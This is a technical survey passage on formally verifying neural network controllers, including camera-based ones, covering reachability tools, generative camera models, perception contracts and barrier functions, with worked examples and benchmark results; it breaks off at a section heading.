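### One navigation task, two controllers

The certificates above require a special training procedure and an extra network. Training can also make an ordinary reachable-set calculation easier, and Sasaki and colleagues describe a benchmark designed to show this. A simulated robot starts in a small square and must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in a goal region at the end. Its controller has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and issues a command every 0.2 seconds.

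The benchmark provides two controllers of this design. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The other was trained by replacing each state with a set of nearby states and updating the weights using the whole set.

| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved, 412 s | proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, 135 s | proved, 22 s |
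| JuliaReach | not proved | proved, 7.6 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the controller trained on sets than on the standard one, and it had to split the starting states repeatedly only for the standard one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. Immrax also verified the controller trained on sets, in 33 seconds, but for a loop with continuous feedback. The tools use different methods to track the network and the plant, so the advantage does not depend on matching the training method to one verifier. However, the comparison covers only one task and one pair of controllers.

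A robust controller can still fail its specification. For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the "less robust" controller safe, but all three tools found that the "more robust" one violates its specification. The "more robust" controller has to keep the pendulum within tighter limits, so the results don't show which controller is better.

### Does certifiability make controllers worse?

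There is good evidence that certifiable networks perform worse at classifying colour photographs. There is much less evidence about controllers, but it suggests that certifiable ones do not perform worse. CT-BaB enlarged the certified regions, and the navigation controller trained on sets provably reaches its goal on time.

One likely reason is that the certified property fits the task better. A classifier certified at radius 8/255 must ignore every pattern that such a perturbation could erase, including ones that help tell the classes apart. A Lyapunov condition requires a controller to bring the system steadily closer to its target, which a good controller would mostly do anyway. The controllers in these studies also have at most eight state variables. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region finely enough for interval bounds to work even when the network isn't simple.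 A controller with thousands of inputs might lose performance as image classifiers do.

The comparisons also omit much of what engineers mean by performance. Shi and colleagues mainly compare verification times and certified regions. A larger certified region may mean that the controller stabilises the system from more states, or only that the verifier can prove more about it. The navigation results include only verdicts and running times, so they do not show whether the controller trained on sets takes a longer path or uses more energy than the standard one.

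## Controllers that read a camera: which images must be covered

When a controller reads a camera, the network's input is an image. To bound the network's command over a range of states, a verifier needs a description of the images the camera could produce from those states. Controllers that read the state directly do not have this problem, because a box of positions and speeds is already a box of network inputs.

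A ball of pixel values wide enough to cover the camera's movement is a poor substitute for the set of images the camera can produce, because almost none of the images in the ball could come from the camera. For example, one aircraft-taxiing controller reads greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, but the view of a runway depends mainly on two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading.

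A camera with two pixels shows how impossible images can spoil a proof. Suppose a vehicle is x to the right of a white stripe that is one pixel wide in the image. At x = 0, the stripe covers half of each pixel. As the vehicle moves right, the stripe moves left in the image, so for x between −0.5 and 0.5 the brightness of the left and right pixels is

L = 0.5 + x and R = 0.5 − x.

Let the controller compute u = 0.5L + 1.5R − 1. Substituting the formulas for L and R gives u = −x. With the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), the next state is 0.5x.

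If x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, each pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges also covers the image in which both pixels are 0.7, which cannot occur because L + R is always 1. The table shows the effect on the next state.

| What the verifier keeps | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each pixel | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Pixels as functions of x, but only a range for the command | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
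| Pixels and command as functions of x | −x | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Only the last calculation shows that the vehicle moves towards the stripe. It requires a formula for the observation map, or at least a sound bound on it. Nobody has a complete formula for the images a real camera produces, so researchers have replaced the camera with models that a verifier can handle.

### Exact geometry of simple scenes

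Some of the earliest work used LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser beams. In a room with straight walls, the distance measured by a beam at a fixed angle is an affine function of the robot's position, meaning linear plus a constant, as long as the beam hits the same wall. For example, if a wall is at position 5 and the robot is at x, a beam aimed straight at the wall measures 5 − x, and a beam at 45 degrees measures √2(5 − x).

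*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) divides the robot's workspace into "imaging-adapted sets". Within each set, one affine formula gives the whole LiDAR image, and the paper's algorithm finds the sets in polynomial time. A solver then chooses which ReLUs are on, and a convex program checks whether this choice is compatible with the network's weights, the robot's dynamics and the LiDAR formula. Reluplex uses a similar search but covers only the network.

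The guarantee assumes that the walls are where the map shows them. The geometry also becomes harder if the robot can turn, because a beam at angle φ to the shortest line to the wall measures (5 − x)/cos φ, which is not affine in φ. *Case Study* (2019) uses an explicit LiDAR model and a steering model for a small autonomous racing car. It varies the number of beams and the network size to test how well existing verifiers scale.

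Modelling a camera requires perspective geometry. In the simplest model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears X/Z focal lengths from the centre of the image. A point on the runway's edge that is 20 metres to the left and between 400 and 500 metres ahead therefore appears between 0.04 and 0.05 focal lengths to the left of centre. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses this geometry to relate an aircraft's position to the image that its landing controller receives, so that a network verifier can take the aircraft's motion into account.

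Such bounds rigorously cover a continuous range of camera positions, but Estornell and colleagues point out that NNLander-VeriF handles only one kind of image change, a rotation combined with a translation. The approach suits a runway because a few straight lines describe most of what matters for landing. The proof does not cover shadows, skid marks or a parked vehicle unless someone adds them to the model.

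In 2023, Habeeb and colleagues took a different geometric approach, grouping camera positions into image-invariant regions that each produce a single image. The controller gives the same command throughout a region, so a verifier can follow regions instead of individual positions. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) notes that this could make verification less complex. Habeeb and colleagues' procedure also searches for unsafe trajectories, which can help retrain the controller.

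### A generator in place of the camera

For scenes that are too complicated to model with explicit geometry, a neural network can learn to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Its generator turns a state and a few random numbers into an image. Its discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The random numbers, called latent variables, represent whatever the state leaves out, such as the position of the dashes along a runway's centre line.

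The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network that maps the state and the latent variables to a command. For the taxiing controller, this reduces the input from 128 pixels to four numbers, and a verifier can treat the combined network like a controller that reads the state.

The controller steers a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a fixed rule converts these estimates into the steering angle

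φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taken at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator. Because their verifier needed a simpler network, they then trained a ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. This loss of variety, called mode collapse, is common in these generators. A proof based on that network would not have covered any view in which a dash is visible.

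The closed-loop analysis divides the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, with p from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees. For each cell, a zonotope-based verifier with branch and bound finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The plant's equations then give a box of possible next states, and every cell that overlaps this box counts as reachable.

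The analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the unproved cells, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no room to turn back. When the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of its direction, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. That region is invariant, so in this model the aircraft never leaves it.

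These results hold for every image that the generator can produce with two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues trained it with values from −1 to 1, but found that values near the ends often gave images with visible defects. Narrowing the range removes those images from the proof, along with any realistic ones that only extreme values could produce. By their own measure of coverage, the loss was not significant.

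### Composition and unrolling

The taxiing analysis overestimates where the aircraft can go because it gives the plant separate ranges for the heading and the steering angle, as in the middle row of the two-pixel table. Rounding the result outwards to whole cells adds more error at every step.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce both errors. They first compose the generator, controller and plant, so that the analysis keeps the link between state and command. They then unroll the loop, treating two or more control steps as one calculation and rounding to cells only at the end. Each unrolled step adds another copy of the networks and another set of latent variables, which makes verification harder.

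α,β-CROWN was tried first on the taxiing system, but it could not produce a result because its initial bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent in the plant's equation becomes infinite. The analysis instead used nnenum to compute exact star sets for the networks, and bounded the plant's nonlinear equations above and below with linear ones.

From a single starting cell, the original method finds 55 reachable cells after two steps, composition alone finds 40, and composition with two-step unrolling finds 25. From the larger starting set that Katz and colleagues used, the three methods produce invariant sets of 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. All three analyses use the same generator and controller, so the difference comes entirely from the verification method.

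The improvements matter more in a second test, in which a car must brake to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle. The generator for this task produces 24 times as many pixel values as the one for taxiing. The states form a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. One-step analysis cannot prove any cell safe, even at large distances and almost no speed.

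The cell sizes explain this result. A car in the slowest row moves at most 0.015 metres per step, one fortieth of a cell. But if it starts near the boundary, it can cross into the next cell, and the calculated set then includes every position in that cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the set extends across all 60 metres to the obstacle, although a car at 0.3 metres per second would have moved at most 1.5 metres.

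For a controller with convolutional layers, simulations found violations starting from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Two-step unrolling proved 384 of the others safe, and three-step unrolling raised that to 2,669, leaving 3,868 undecided. Longer unrolling took too much computation. When Cai and colleagues reduced the control rate from 20 to 5 times a second, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 percent, because the car moved further between roundings. The slower controller was easier to verify but slightly worse at braking, with 4.4 percent more cells found unsafe in simulation.

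For a version with transformer layers, three-step unrolling left 7.8 percent of the cells undecided. In all the braking tests, the four latent variables ranged only from −0.01 to 0.01, so the proofs probably cover little variation in lighting or in the appearance of the car ahead.

Networks of this kind also appear in the annual open-loop competition. Its cGAN benchmark joins a generator to a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle, and the property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. In LinearizeNN, the property is that the taxiing controller's command stays close to a linear function of the state over a small region. Proving this gives a bound of the form u = −x + e, with a limit on e, which a closed-loop tool can use directly. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 nnenum entered both benchmarks and CORA entered neither.

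### Bounds on images that move

A verifier can also bound the operations that produce an image directly, without a network trained to imitate them. These methods began with classifiers. If a picture rotates by an angle κ, each new pixel takes its value from a point in the original, usually by averaging the four nearest pixels. Its brightness is therefore a function of κ, though often a complicated one.

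In 2019, Balunović and colleagues developed DeepG, which encloses this function between two straight lines for each pixel. It first fits the lines to sampled values of κ, then calculates an upper bound on how far the function could cross them between samples and shifts them by that amount. Suppose a pixel's brightness is κ² for κ between 0 and 1, and the samples are 0, 0.5 and 1. The line 0.5κ lies on or below all three sampled values, but it is too high between 0 and 0.5, by at most 0.0625 at κ = 0.25. So 0.5κ − 0.0625 is a valid lower bound for every κ in the range. The choice of samples affects only how tight the bound is, as in DualApp's treatment of sigmoids.

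Semantify-NN, published in 2020, adds the image transformation to the network as extra layers and runs a verifier on the result. Estornell and colleagues report that this often gives loose bounds, and that DeepG's bounds are much tighter than interval bounds. Semantify-NN and DeepG both apply one transformation to the whole image, and both were developed for single decisions, not closed loops.

A moving camera is harder to model than a rotating picture because near objects shift more than distant ones and can hide them. The MetaRoom benchmark tests classifiers of indoor objects under small camera movements in simulated rooms, and nnenum was also run on it in 2025. The benchmark is open-loop because the classifier's answer does not affect where the camera goes next.

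Similar calculations are possible for scenes reconstructed from photographs. Gaussian splatting, a popular representation, describes a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them using explicit formulas, so a verifier can in principle bound each pixel over a range of camera positions. These bounds cover every view of the reconstruction within that range, but they cover the real scene only if the reconstruction is accurate and the lighting and objects have not changed.

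### From a range of states to the next one

Estornell and colleagues bring pixel bounds into the closed loop by treating every object in the scene separately. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. Suppose the first arm's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees, the second arm's between 10 and 13 degrees, and the first arm is 40 pixels long. One round of the analysis proceeds as follows:

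1. Convert the states into movements in the picture. The first arm rotates by 45 to 50 degrees. The second rotates by 10 to 13 degrees and also moves with the end of the first, whose horizontal position is between 25.7 and 28.3 pixels from the joint and whose vertical position is between 28.3 and 30.6.
2. Use DeepG to bound the pixels of each arm by linear functions of these movements. Do the same for each arm's mask α, which gives the share of a pixel that the arm covers.
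3. Blend the arms and the background into a single image, with linear bounds on every pixel.
4. Pass these bounds through the controller with CROWN to bound the command.
5. Pass the range of states and the bounds on the command through the plant's equations to enclose the next states. Then return to step 1.

The blending in step 3 is called alpha compositing. With one object of brightness c on a background of brightness b, the pixel's value is

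αc + (1 − α)b.

If c = 0.9, b = 0.2 and α lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the pixel is between 0.41 and 0.55. Treating α and 1 − α as independent would widen the range to 0.37 to 0.59. With several objects, the formula multiplies the masks together so that objects in front hide those behind. CROWN bounds these products by linear functions.

CROWN normally starts from a range for each input. Estornell and colleagues modified it to accept linear bounds from DeepG, so that all pixels still depend on the same few movements. This moves the analysis past the first row of the two-pixel table, but it reaches the last row only if step 5 also keeps the command as a function of the state.

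They tested the method on Acrobot and two other standard simulated tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright). Each controller had six fully connected layers and read colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The table gives the time in seconds to bound the observation map.

| Task | 10 × 10 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
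| Pendulum | 0.12 | 1.13 | 4.32 |
| CartPole | 2.48 | 5.96 | 17.28 |
| Acrobot | 2.34 | 6.03 | 26.20 |

A hundredfold increase in pixels raised the time by a factor of 7 to 36. The method gave useful reachable sets for several steps. Estornell and colleagues report that earlier methods could not produce even one step for CartPole or Acrobot under these transformations. The bounds grew looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm, which moves more than the first. They were also somewhat looser for larger images, but each image size had its own controller, so differences in the controllers' behaviour may explain part of this.

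The guarantee is sound for scenes that consist of the listed objects moving in the assumed ways. These simulations meet that condition because a program draws two bars on a plain background. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real scene would need a further argument to connect it to the model.

### Deterministic world models

Latent variables make a generator more flexible, but they also enlarge the set of images at every step. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove them in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. Their world model is a network that maps each state to a single 96 × 96 greyscale image, so uncertainty in the image comes only from uncertainty in the state.

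The model's training loss penalizes differences between the real and generated images, and also differences between the commands the controller gives for them. The second term is needed because images with similar pixels can still produce different commands. For the two-pixel camera, where the command is u = 0.5L + 1.5R − 1, raising both pixels by 0.05 changes the command by 0.1. Lowering L by 0.15 and raising R by 0.05 changes the image more but leaves the command unchanged.

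The first version of the paper used star sets to verify the simulated tasks CartPole, Pendulum and MountainCar (in which an underpowered car must climb a hill). A later revision used faster linear bounds and added a braking task in the driving simulator CARLA. With the same starting boxes and verifier, the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than those based on a cGAN.

Part of this gain comes from covering fewer images. In the three simple tasks, the simulator always draws the same image for a given state, so one image per state is enough and latent variables only add error. But a road can look different from the same position at different hours. Geng and colleagues expect that their model may work less well with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

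Even without latent variables, the camera and controller account for most of the looseness in the bounds. Geng and colleagues estimate this by comparing the full bounds with bounds computed from the actual range of commands, found by dense sampling. On average, the camera and controller cause 67 to 78 percent of the excess width, depending on the task. Their share is 36 to 62 percent for small starting boxes, where the images hardly differ, and 83 to 96 percent for boxes ten times as wide.

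The verifier therefore has to split the starting states, and the best variable to split may be one that the image doesn't show. A single image of a cart doesn't show its speed, for example, but the speed determines where the cart will be in later images. Under action-guided splitting, the rule in the revised paper, the verifier looks for the variable that makes the controller's actions diverge most over a run. The table gives the percentage of the starting set still undecided after 400 seconds for the first two tasks and 800 seconds for the others.

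| Task | Variables | Uniform splitting | Best other rule tested | Action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 22.68 | 4.29 | 4.31 |
| CartPole | 4 | 27.46 | 17.94 | 8.18 |
| Braking | 4 | 87.21 | 60.96 | 55.55 |

The new rule has no clear advantage with two variables, but on CartPole it leaves less than half as much undecided as the next best rule. It makes 34 percent of its CartPole splits on the cart's speed, compared with 6 percent for a rule based on the property being proved. In the braking task, more than half of the new rule's splits are on brake strength and the car's basic deceleration, neither of which is visible in the camera image. Over half of the starting set for that task is still undecided at the end.

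### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

A proof about generated images applies to a real camera only if the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver, or one close enough to it. Katz et al., Cai et al., and Geng et al. all acknowledge this limitation. Better verifiers do not remove it, because even an exact reachable set for the generator leaves out the images the generator cannot produce.

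Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, turn the requirement into an explicit assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s and environment ω, where ω includes things like the lighting, and let g(s, z) be the generated image with latent variables z. They assume that for every s and ω, some z satisfies

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

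Under this assumption, a verifier can cover all real images by allowing each generated image to change by up to ε. Ma and colleagues prove by induction over the time steps that the resulting reachable set contains the real one. This again uses a pixel ball, but the ball only has to cover the generator's errors, not the camera's movement.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the formulas for L and R are the generator and each real pixel may differ from its formula by up to ε. The command then differs from −x by at most 0.5ε + 1.5ε = 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the next state is 0.5x + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1, and the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is invariant. In general, the smallest invariant interval extends 4ε on each side of zero. Once ε exceeds 0.125, that interval is wider than the range from −0.5 to 0.5 where the formulas hold, and the proof fails.

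A valid ε is hard to find. The assumption must hold for the worst state and the worst environment, and no finite set of photographs is certain to include them. If one photograph is 0.08 away from the nearest generated image, ε must be at least 0.08, but it may need to be much larger. Samples can show that a proposed ε is too small, but they cannot prove that it is large enough. Ma and colleagues say that in practice the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently expressive generator, but they give no value of ε for any of their generators.

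Katz and colleagues had measured such distances four years earlier. For each training image, they kept the state fixed and used a network verifier to find the nearest image that the generator could produce. Their recall metric is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. The generator used for the taxiing proof scored clearly better on this metric than the one with mode collapse. In its worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle, and the state was near the limit of the permitted range.

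The metric is useful for choosing between generators, but it does not extend the proof to images the generator cannot produce. It uses only training images, all from one stretch of runway in one simulator. Katz and colleagues also did not expand the set of generated images to include those within the measured distances before verifying the controller, so the proof does not strictly cover even the training images that the generator failed to match. They left adding pixel noise to the generated images, and covering other weather and times of day, to future work.

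Another option is to compare trajectories instead of images. Katz and colleagues simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, once with images from the flight simulator and once with generated ones, and found similar paths. In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues ran the system with both kinds of images from many random starts and recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories for each start. From these distances, they calculated a margin. For a new start drawn from the same distribution, the distance should stay within this margin with at least 95 percent probability. The table shows the margin and its effect on the proofs. The last two columns give the share of successful starting cells that the verifier could confirm, meaning those from which all 100 sampled runs reached the goal.

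| Task | Margin with a cGAN | Margin with the world model | Confirmed without the margin | Confirmed with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

In CartPole, the pole must finish within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. The statistical margin widens the final set by 0.093 radians on each side, which uses up 44 percent of that allowance. CartPole is also unstable, so a small error in one image can grow over the following steps. The later revision omits the statistical margin. It states that the certificates hold only for the loop with the world model and leaves their transfer to the real system to future work.

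Even the "real" images in these comparisons came from a simulator, so the margins measure how closely one program's images match another's. A physical camera would add effects that neither program includes. Ma and colleagues went beyond simulation with a small racing car in a physical miniature city. They took 400 photographs, labelled the car's state in each by hand, and used them to adapt a generator trained on CARLA images. The generated images were greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels. The car's controller performed well and had a higher certified safety probability than the alternatives, but that probability still depends on the unmeasured ε.

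## From a perception error bound to a safe controller

In many robots and aircraft, a perception network estimates the state, such as the vehicle's distance from the lane centre, from a camera image, and a separate controller computes the command from that estimate. Engineers can divide the safety proof the same way. One part bounds the perception error, the difference between the estimated and the true state. The other proves that the controller keeps the system safe for every error within that bound. Unlike an end-to-end analysis, the controller's proof needs no model of the images, but engineers still have to establish the error bound.

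### An error budget

Take the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), and let the states outside [−1, 1] be unsafe. The network reports x + e instead of x, where |e| ≤ ε, and the controller commands u = −(x + e). Substituting this into the plant's equation gives

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − e.

From any state in [−1, 1], the next state is at most 0.5 + ε in magnitude. The interval is therefore invariant if the perception error bound ε is at most 0.5. If ε > 0.5, an error of e = −ε at x = 1 moves the state out of the interval in one step.

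Suppose the network's true worst error is 0.4. The next state is then at most 0.9, and the loop is safe. But if a verifier can only prove that the error is at most 0.6, the bound on the next state is 1.1, which is too large to prove the loop safe. Testing can underestimate the worst error, so the largest error in a set of test images can fit the budget even when the true worst error does not.

We can also complete the proof by changing the controller instead of tightening the bound on the network. With the stronger command u = −1.5(x + e), the next state is −1.5e, which is at most 0.9 in magnitude even for errors of 0.6. This controller tolerates errors up to 2/3, the highest limit for any controller proportional to the estimate on this plant.

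The error bound may also depend on the state. With the original controller, the proof needs only

0.5|x| + ε(x) ≤ 1,

which allows an error of 1 at the centre but only 0.5 at the edges. A certified bound of 0.6 for |x| ≤ 0.8 and 0.5 elsewhere would be enough. In this example, perception has to be most accurate near the edge of the safe set, where a training set collected during normal driving probably has the fewest images.

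### Measurement-robust barrier functions

The barrier functions discussed earlier certify a finished controller. A control barrier function instead restricts the command while the system runs. If the safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0, the command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

for some α > 0, so h may fall quickly when it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. A safety filter takes the command that an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to meet this condition.

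The filter needs the true state, which a camera-based system doesn't have. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the condition at the estimated state x̂ and add a safety margin. For a plant whose rate of change is linear in the command, dh/dt has one part that comes from the plant's own motion and another that comes from the command u. The new condition is

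dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α·h(x̂),

with dh/dt also calculated at x̂. The constants limit how fast three quantities can change with the state: L₁ the plant's own contribution to dh/dt, L₂ the term α·h, and L₃ the effect of the command. Every controller that meets the condition and responds continuously enough to the estimate keeps the system in the safe set, as long as the error never exceeds ε.

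For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the limit x ≤ 1, let h = 1 − x and α = 1. With perfect perception, the condition is u ≤ 1 − 2x. Here L₁ and L₂ are 1 and L₃ is 0, so the robust version is u ≤ 1 − 2x̂ − 2ε. If the estimate is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the filter lowers the highest permitted command from 0 to −0.4. The true state could be 0.7, where the perfect-perception condition also requires u ≤ −0.4, so the margin is no larger than necessary for this plant. The margin can be too large for other plants, because it adds the worst changes in the three quantities even if they cannot occur together.

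The last term matters when the effect of the command depends on the state. In that case, a strong correction based on a wrong estimate can do harm, so the filter has to balance the size of a command against its benefit.

Dean and colleagues also calculate how much error each state tolerates and use this to decide where to collect training images. They model the error at a state as at most Lγ + c/√n, where n is the number of training examples within distance γ, and L and c are constants of the learning method. With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, a state that tolerates an error of 0.2 needs 12 nearby examples, while one that tolerates only 0.1 needs more than 100. The model comes from a high-probability bound for one class of regression methods, so it isn't a worst-case bound for neural networks in general.

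They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing vehicle with two wheels. When the measured pitch angle was always 0.2 too low, the vehicle left the safe set with the ordinary filter but not with the robust one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the position and pitch. But the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem did not apply to that run. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ were also estimated from the slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, so they would be too small if there were steeper slopes between those points.

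The theorem has other conditions that many robots do not meet. A single measurement must determine the whole state, but one photograph usually doesn't show speed. The command must also be unlimited, and real motors have limits. Engineers often let the filter violate the safety condition at a high penalty so that it always has a solution, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed filter does not necessarily enforce safety.

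### Perception contracts

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has two requirements:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop is safe if the controller receives any estimate from M(x) at every step.

Correctness and conformance together imply that the real system is safe. In the earlier example, the interval from x − ε(x) to x + ε(x) is a contract. It satisfies correctness whenever 0.5|x| + ε(x) ≤ 1, and whether conformance holds depends on the network.

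*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) derives the set of acceptable estimates from the safety requirement. It divides the states into cells and fits a linear function to the network's estimates in each cell, which allows for systematic bias. An optimiser then finds the distance from this fitted value to the nearest estimate that would make the controller break the safety requirement. The acceptable estimates are those in a ball around the fitted value, with a radius slightly smaller than that distance. In the example, with an unbiased network, the cell from 0.9 to 1 would have a radius of 0.5 and the cell from 0 to 0.1 a radius of 0.95.

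The result is a safe approximate abstraction, a simple set-valued function that stands in for the camera and network. Hsieh and colleagues insert it into the C code of the controller and the plant model, then check the complete program with CBMC, a verification tool for C. The abstraction is safe by construction, but it may not contain all of the network's estimates. They therefore measure its precision, the share of sampled estimates that fall inside it.

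They applied the method to a simulated electric car that uses the lane-detection network LaneNet, on straight roads by day and at dawn. In the finest of three divisions, which had 160 cells, precision exceeded 90 percent in several cells. Precision was higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads. But it was very low near the lane centre, where the car was safest.

The safety requirement explains this. To prove that the car stays in its lane, Hsieh and colleagues required that its tracking error never increase from one step to the next. In the one-variable example, the corresponding requirement is |x(t+1)| ≤ |x(t)|, which permits a perception error of only 0.5|x|, and therefore none at x = 0. Requiring only that x stay within [−1, 1] would permit an error of 1 there. The network can thus be accurate enough for safety and still fail the condition chosen for the proof. The same thing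 happened with a farm robot that drives between rows of maize and tobacco.

Hsieh and colleagues warn that a precision of 90 percent does not mean the car is safe with 90 percent probability. They sampled states and environments uniformly, whereas a car encounters some of them far more often than others.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, instead start with conformance by fitting a contract that contains a chosen share of sampled estimates. They then compute the closed loop's reachable sets under this contract. If these sets leave the safe region, the algorithm divides the starting states, removes environments in which perception is poor, and fits the contract again. It returns either a set of acceptable environments or a set of starting states and environments from which the system fails.

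They tested it on simulated aircraft landings and drone races. The aircraft's perception system finds points on the runway with a neural network and calculates the aircraft's position from them. This system is far too complicated for a neural network verifier, but building a contract for it only requires samples of its inputs and outputs.

| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
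| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Sampled estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe simulations in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulations in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm found dangerous conditions that a designer might have missed. The landing system failed in nearly normal ambient light when the sun was at certain angles, because glare hid the runway points. At the same angles, it worked in much dimmer ambient light.

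The safety proof assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract. In 30 simulated landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates did, but an average of 14 per landing fell outside. One trajectory also left the computed reachable sets, though it stayed safe. An estimate outside the contract rarely causes an accident, but the proof does not cover the rest of that landing. The contract still shows which conditions are dangerous and how accurate perception has to be, and the simulations support both findings.

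A controller can also use contracts while the system runs. It doesn't know the true state, so it needs the reverse calculation, from an estimate to the states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a function that maps each estimate to a bound on its error, so the controller can compensate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, learn the set of possible states and make the controller act on the riskiest one. For example, if the car ahead seems to be 20 metres away but could be as close as 15, the controller acts as if it were 15 metres away.

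Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control in different weather, using 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and those drives took 2.8 percent longer on average. The researchers suggest that it may have failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not contain the true state, which would again be a failure of conformance.

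### Certified keypoints and poses

Neural network verifiers can sometimes bound the perception error directly. A common way to estimate an object's pose, its position and orientation relative to the camera, is to find known points on the object (keypoints) with a neural network and then solve a geometric problem called perspective-n-point. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) certifies both stages for a system that locates a parked aeroplane from 23 keypoints.

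The method works backwards from the required accuracy to the pixel error the network is allowed. For example, two keypoints on wingtips 30 metres apart, seen square-on from 300 metres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, appear 100 pixels apart. If each can be off by one pixel, the measured separation lies between 98 and 102 pixels, and the calculated distance between 294 and 306 metres. To keep the distance error to about 6 metres, the network must therefore find each wingtip to within one pixel. At 600 metres, the same pixel error changes the calculated distance by up to 25 metres.

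Luo and colleagues do this calculation for the full pose and make the pixel limits as large as possible. For each keypoint, the network scores every pixel by how likely it is to be that point. They must prove that the highest-scoring pixel always lies within the allowed distance of the keypoint. This has the same form as a classification property, with pixels as classes. They also replace the softmax, which verifiers handle poorly, with an averaging step.

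The input set consists of one original image, several altered versions of it and all weighted averages of these images. The set represents changes in brightness and contrast exactly, and fog, dust or blur approximately. It does not represent movement, because averaging two photographs with a wingtip in different places produces two faint wingtips instead of one in between.

Each certificate also covers only one original image and its perturbations, while the error budget requires a bound at every state the loop may visit. For example, a certificate for the view from 300 metres does not cover the view from 290 metres. A verifier would also have to account for the camera's movement, for example with the geometric methods developed for end-to-end controllers.

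Separate limits for each keypoint can also reject harmless errors. If both wingtips shift by three pixels in the same direction, the calculated distance is unchanged, although each point exceeds the one-pixel limit. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore verifies all keypoints jointly.

### CARRL: choosing the action with the best certified value

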